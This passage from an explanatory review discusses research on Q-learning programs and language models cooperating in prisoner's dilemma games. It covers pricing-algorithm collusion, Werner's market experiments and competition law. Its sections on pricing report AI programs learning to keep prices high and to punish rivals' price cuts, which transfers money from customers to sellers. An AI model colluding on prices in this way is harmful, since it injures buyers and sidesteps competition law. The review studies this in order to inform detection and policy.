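Across the four most cooperative games, win-stay-lose-shift becomes steadily more common as exploration increases and is the most common strategy from ν = 100 upwards. Win-shift-lose-shift declines at high exploration levels. This fits the explanation above, because random moves take a program into situations it otherwise neglects, giving it more chances to correct its outdated estimates. When Kasberger and colleagues kept the chance of a random move at 5 per cent or more, win-shift-lose-shift also became rarer but did not disappear. The starting values of the Q-matrix made little difference to which strategies the programs learned.

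The learning rate (α) affects the programs' strategies mainly at its lowest value, 0.05. In the same four games, about 70 per cent of programs always defect at that rate, compared with about 20 per cent at higher rates.

Stranger matching, in which partners change, alters the programs' strategies much more. Win-shift-lose-shift disappears, win-stay-lose-shift mostly disappears, and most of the little cooperation that remains comes from grim trigger. The finding that programs hardly ever use grim trigger therefore holds only for programs that keep the same partner.

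The paper does not explain the change. Part of the reason may be that when two programs using grim trigger play without a break, one random defection ends cooperation, which returns only if both randomly cooperate in the same round. A new supergame gives both players a fresh start. But fresh starts cannot be the whole reason, because win-shift-lose-shift and win-stay-lose-shift remained the main cooperative strategies when the same two programs played many separate supergames. Changing partners probably also makes it harder for two programs to switch to cooperation at the same time, which win-shift-lose-shift depends on.

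### What theory predicts

An equilibrium condition shows where learning could settle, but not whether programs will get there. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that programs can move from always defect to win-stay-lose-shift, and that they pass through win-shift-lose-shift on the way. (They call it "lose-shift".)

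First, as described above, the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls below the estimate for cooperating, and the programs begin to alternate. While they alternate, the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation moves towards the value of the alternating cycle, which is 724 points at R = 48 and δ = 0.95. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation is higher than this, the programs start to cooperate then too, which is win-stay-lose-shift. Permanent cooperation is worth 960 points, so a program that stays with win-shift-lose-shift undervalues it.

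This suggests that many of the alternating programs in "Algorithmic Cooperation" stopped partway to full cooperation, which would also fit the shift towards win-stay-lose-shift at higher exploration levels. However, the proof does not cover those programs. It requires high starting values, but the baseline values are low, although early random play can raise them. It also assumes self-play, in which both players share one Q-matrix and so always change strategy together. With some exploration, the theorem guarantees only that the programs reach one of the two strategies, for small enough learning and exploration rates.

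Two separate learners are harder to analyse, and chance plays a larger part. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied such pairs with a one-round memory. They found that random fluctuations in the learning process favour cooperation, as do a high weight on future rewards, a low exploration rate and a small learning rate. Bertrand and colleagues cite this work as evidence that cooperation usually survives without self-play, and that players move between strategies but mostly use win-stay-lose-shift.

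Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied programs that never stop exploring or learning. These programs keep changing strategies, so the researchers measured how much time the programs spend using each one. Grim trigger was practically absent, as it was in "Algorithmic Cooperation" under partner matching. Win-shift-lose-shift, which Meylahn and Schäfer call "anti-grim trigger", appeared mostly when the reward for mutual cooperation was close to the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. This matches its high share in "Algorithmic Cooperation" at R = 48, where the two payoffs differ by only 2 points.

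Meylahn and Schäfer also derived a rule for when cooperation should prevail. For each equilibrium, they found the situation in which the values of the two actions are closest, because that is where random fluctuations can most easily change which is higher. The equilibrium with the larger minimum gap should be more stable. With very little exploration, the minimum gap is 13 points for always defect and δ(R − 25) − (50 − R) for win-stay-lose-shift. The rule predicted the outcomes of their own simulations well, but they tested it only for discount factors up to 0.85.

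The closest comparison in "Algorithmic Cooperation" is the check that kept random moves at 5 per cent or more. At that exploration rate, the rule predicts that cooperation will prevail at R = 48 if δ is above 0.74, and never at R = 40 or 32. If a cooperation rate above half counts as prevailing, its predictions are correct in ten of the twelve games. The rule wrongly predicts cooperation at R = 48 and δ = 0.75, where the rate was 16 per cent, and defection at R = 40 and δ = 0.95, where it was 74 per cent. Always predicting defection would have been correct in nine games, so the rule adds little here.

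## What does the study show about collusion between pricing algorithms?

Two sellers of the same product are in a prisoner's dilemma when each can gain by undercutting the other but both earn less once both have cut their prices. Keeping the price high is cooperating, and undercutting is defecting. Suppose that 60 customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and that the product costs nothing to make. If the sellers can charge 4 or 3, their profits are:

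| Your profit | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 3 |
|---|---|---|
| You charge 4 | 120 | 0 |
| You charge 3 | 180 | 90 |

The customers make no choices in this game, but they spend 240 in total when both sellers charge 4 and 180 when both charge 3. Everything the sellers gain by cooperating therefore comes from their customers.

Two simulation studies started much of the current debate about pricing programs. Emilio Calvano and co-authors (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices for competing products, and Timo Klein (2021) studied such programs in a market where sellers take turns setting prices. According to Kasberger and colleagues' summary, the programs often learned to keep prices high. If one program cut its price, average prices dropped and then gradually rose again, which looks like punishment followed by a return to cooperation. The programs' strategies are hard to describe because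 these markets have so many possible prices. Strategies are much easier to identify in a game with two actions.

### Two claims about policy

Kasberger and colleagues conclude that much the same conditions favour collusion between Q-learning programs as between people, and that strategy frequency estimation could help competition authorities detect collusion between programs. They add that a game with two actions may not capture the range of strategies in real markets, where sellers choose among many prices.

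The first claim is right about the direction of the effects, since programs and people both cooperate more when R or δ is higher. In a market, δ is high if sellers change their prices often, and R is close to 50 if undercutting brings in little extra profit. But an authority also needs to know how favourable the conditions must be before sellers collude. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, people often cooperated and the baseline programs almost never did. An authority that relied on its experience with human sellers would wrongly expect these programs to collude in such a market.

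How often the programs cooperate also depends on how much they explored in training, which outsiders cannot see in market data. More exploration raised cooperation in some games and lowered it in others. The study leaves out conditions that matter in real markets, such as the number of sellers.

For the second claim, the researchers tested their method under unusually good conditions. Their programs had stopped learning, and they could make one of them err to see how its partner reacted. An authority with only a record of past prices can't run that test. If two sellers have charged the same high price for a year, the authority can't tell from the record whether they would punish a price cut or ignore it. Real prices do change, but costs and demand change too, so it can be hard to tell which price cuts are reactions to a rival.

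The method also needs a list of candidate strategies, and the number of possible strategies grows very quickly with the number of prices. A program with a one-round memory has 16 possible strategies when there are two players with two actions each, but more than 10²⁸ when there are two sellers with six prices each. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, simulated markets with six prices and examined the 100 best-performing outcomes with three sellers. In 53 per cent of them, the programs punished a price cut with their own sequence of prices, usually for more than one round. Of these sequences, 81 per cent occurred only once, so a list drawn up in advance probably wouldn't include them.

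The method would work better in an audit. With access to the software, an authority could run it against test opponents, make those opponents cut prices at any time, and record how the software responds. An auditor could read the strategy of a Q-learning program with a short memory directly from its Q-matrix, so the method would be most useful for software without a readable table, such as a neural network.

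### A market where programs collude more than people

Tobias Werner, who co-wrote "Algorithmic Cooperation", got a different result in his own market experiment. In that market, two or three sellers offer the same product to 60 simulated customers, each willing to pay up to 4. Sellers choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5 and have no costs. The competitive price is 1, and the sellers' joint profit is highest at a price of 4.

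The discount factor is 0.95 for both people and programs. People played three supergames of 25, 17 and 11 rounds online and met new rivals in each. The markets without programs had 60 participants in pairs and 63 in groups of three. The programs had a one-round memory and trained against one another until their preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Werner ran 1,000 simulations for each market size and found these average market prices:

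| Market | People, first supergame | People, second | People, third | Trained programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.14 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three sellers | 1.57 | 1.95 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the programs charged almost the full monopoly price, and in every supergame they charged significantly more than people did. With three sellers, they charged more than people in the first two supergames, but there was no significant difference by the third.

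Many real markets contain both human sellers and programs, so Werner also had people compete with his best-performing program. It used a version of win-stay-lose-shift, charging 4 if all sellers had charged 4 or all had charged 1 in the last round, and 1 otherwise. With one person and one program, the average price over all three supergames was 2.61, close to the 2.48 in markets with two people. With two people and one program, it was 1.32, compared with 1.86 among three people, but the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.07). Most pairs of people facing the program failed to coordinate with it and ended up at the competitive price.

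Because the program went back to cooperating so quickly, people could also exploit it. A person could charge 1, wait for the program to return to 4, undercut it at 3 and then start again. Werner estimates that 29 per cent of people facing one program did this in the last supergame. The strategy earned an average of 105 per round against one program, less than the 120 from steady cooperation, but against two such programs it earned 100 instead of 80.

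### Why the two studies differ

Werner's two-seller programs held prices almost at the maximum, while the baseline programs in "Algorithmic Cooperation" cooperated only 55 per cent of the time at R = 40 and the same δ of 0.95. The temptation to undercut does not explain this difference, because the ratio of gain to loss is the same in both settings. At R = 40, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 10 points and then loses 15 in each round of mutual defection. In Werner's market, a seller who undercuts from 4 to 3 gains 60 and then loses 90 in each round at the competitive price.

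Exploration is a more likely explanation. It fades much more slowly in the settings Werner used for two sellers, where the chance of a random move halves about every 69 million rounds, compared with every 1,300 in the baseline of "Algorithmic Cooperation". His programs have to learn 216 estimates instead of 8, but their exploration level ν is still roughly 100,000, compared with 20 in the baseline and 1,000 at the highest level that Kasberger and colleagues tried. Every setting Werner tried for two sellers has a ν above 50.

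At ν = 1,000, the programs in "Algorithmic Cooperation" also slightly exceeded the human average at R = 40 and δ = 0.95. The two studies therefore agree more than their main conclusions suggest. Two programs can match or exceed people when they explore heavily and give future payoffs a lot of weight. But nobody has run the same settings in both games, so this explanation remains untested.

Werner also chose his settings differently from Kasberger and colleagues, who took their baseline from earlier research. He picked the program that scored best on a measure combining profit with resistance to exploitation, as a firm might, and used its settings. With two sellers, the choice made little difference, because hardly any programs learned to charge the competitive price, whatever their settings. With three, 53 per cent of runs across all settings ended at the competitive price, compared with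 1 per cent at the settings Werner chose. Werner reports similar results for other settings, but the programs' ability to match people in three-seller markets seems to depend on tuning.

Werner tested the number of sellers directly and found that moving from two sellers to three lowered the programs' price by 1.72, but lowered people's price in their last supergame by only 0.44. This again suggests that the same conditions affect both programs and people, but by very different amounts.

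The payoffs help explain the programs' large drop. With three sellers, a seller that undercuts the others by lowering its price from 4 to 3 gains 100, because it takes all the customers instead of a third of them. It then loses only 60, or 57 after discounting, from one round at the competitive price, so the one-round punishment of win-stay-lose-shift no longer deters undercutting. A two-round punishment would deter it, with a loss of 111, but programs with a one-round memory can learn a longer punishment only by coordinating on a sequence of different prices.

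People also did worse in Werner's market than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 40 and δ = 0.95, they cooperated 93 per cent of the time in the last supergame. In the third supergame of Werner's two-seller market, their average price was 61 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The comparison is rough because prices and cooperation rates are different measures, but much of the programs' lead in Werner's study seems to come from weaker human cooperation.

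One possible reason is experience, since people played only three supergames in Werner's study and up to 15 in the prisoner's dilemma. Werner tested this by having people play six supergames, and the programs still colluded more than people did when there were two sellers. Another possible reason is that people find it harder to settle on the same high price without talking when there are six prices to choose from. Neither study tested this by changing only the number of prices.

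There is also some evidence from a real market. According to Werner, Stephanie Assad and co-authors (2024) found that margins in German petrol markets with two or three stations rose once the competing stations adopted pricing software. This resembles Werner's result for two sellers, but Assad and her co-authors could not see what the stations' software did.

### Is this collusion?

Kasberger and colleagues describe collusion as cooperation in which punishment deters deviations, so high prices alone do not prove it. They report finding retaliation and matching strategies, which economists regard as signs of collusion, but many of their baseline programs did not use such strategies. In the four most cooperative games, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift together accounted for only 16 to 37 per cent of programs. At R = 48, more than half played win-shift-lose-shift, which does not deter undercutting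 and in a market would make both sellers' prices alternate between high and low.

Q-learning programs can even cooperate when they have no memory and therefore cannot punish anyone. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how. Take the game with R = 40, and suppose that each program keeps one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting and ignores future rounds:

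1. While both cooperate, each program's estimate for cooperating stays near 40. Occasional random defections earn 50, so the estimate for defecting rises until one program switches to defecting.
2. Its partner now earns only 12 by cooperating and soon switches too.
3. Both earn 25, so their estimates for defecting fall. They rarely try cooperating, so those estimates stay out of date and too high.
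4. Once defecting looks worse than cooperating, both return to cooperation at about the same time.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling" and show that it can keep prices high without reward or punishment. It disappears if the programs update the estimates for all actions at the same speed, so a marketplace could help prevent it by telling sellers what their other prices would have earned. Kasberger and colleagues also cite Dolgopolov (2024), who shows that Q-learning can lead to cooperation without memory.

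Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) raise a different objection. As Meylahn and Schäfer summarise it, they argue that the programs' declining experimentation is a main cause of the high prices, and that apparent punishment may be a by-product of learning. For example, a program that has almost stopped experimenting may keep its price high because it never learned what undercutting would earn. If it lowers its price after a rival does, that response could be left over from early training.

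One reply is that the punishments often make undercutting unprofitable, whatever their origin. Werner found that the programs' strategies did so in 81.4 per cent of two-seller runs and 62.7 per cent of three-seller runs. Another is that cooperative strategies still prevailed in some games when Meylahn and Schäfer kept exploration constant instead of letting it fade. They suggest measuring collusion by the share of time that programs keep prices high, since the harm to buyers depends on how long those prices last.

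The programs in "Algorithmic Cooperation" that kept making random moves throughout training also cooperated in some games. Programs can therefore learn to cooperate without making random moves less often over time, although how a program explores can determine whether it cooperates.

Buyers pay the same high price whether programs sustain it by punishing undercutting or through a learning error, but the remedy may differ. Better feedback can remove the error that Banchio and Mantegazza describe. It would not necessarily help against programs that have correctly learned that undercutting leads to losses.

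### Do the findings apply to language models?

Firms could also ask a language model to set prices. In the July 2023 version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues had two copies of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 play all twelve games. They ran 250 conversations per game, each lasting ten rounds. They told the model the payoffs and the chance the game would continue, and instructed it to maximise its total payoff.

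The model cooperated in about 75 to 82 per cent of its choices in every game. Even at R = 32 and δ = 0.50, where people mostly defected, it cooperated 76 per cent of the time. So the claim that the same conditions favour cooperation in programs and people does not hold for this model, as the researchers acknowledge.

Some later language models, unlike GPT-3.5, clearly responded to a change in incentives. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, a benchmark in which six models played one another in several games. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), they averaged 0.072 when the games were played once and 0.587 when they were repeated. But comparing single with repeated games is a much cruder test than varying δ and R separately. Tewolde also warns that cooperation between AI agents can be collusion at other people's expense.

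*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment with 234 participants, some paired with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and others with each other as a comparison group. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of its supergames and rarely defected first. After a person defected, it punished for longer than human players did. Its play most resembled tit-for-tat, which would count as a punishment strategy in a pricing game. However, the experiment used only one payoff table and one δ (0.8), so it does not show whether the model would cooperate less when the gains from cooperation are smaller.

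Chatting once before each supergame raised people's cooperation with GPT-5.2 from 49 to 84 per cent of rounds, and chatting before every round raised it to 85 per cent. Language models could propose a price to a rival in plain words, whereas Q-learning programs can communicate only through their moves. But Anwar and Georgalos did not study two models talking to each other, and none of these three studies had language models set prices.

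### Competition law

The difference between talking and learning matters in law because the main rules against cartels in the United States and the European Union prohibit agreements and similar forms of coordination between firms, and a high price alone does not break them. Meylahn and Schäfer, citing legal and economic scholars, write that collusion between pricing algorithms is "most likely to be legal under current antitrust law". In their 2023 version, Kasberger and colleagues compared their programs' behavior with the legal idea of a "meeting of minds". Each program only tries to increase its own payoff, but two together can produce much the same outcome as an agreement. Evidence that a program punishes price cuts could therefore support an economist's finding of collusion without proving that the firms using it had agreed to anything.
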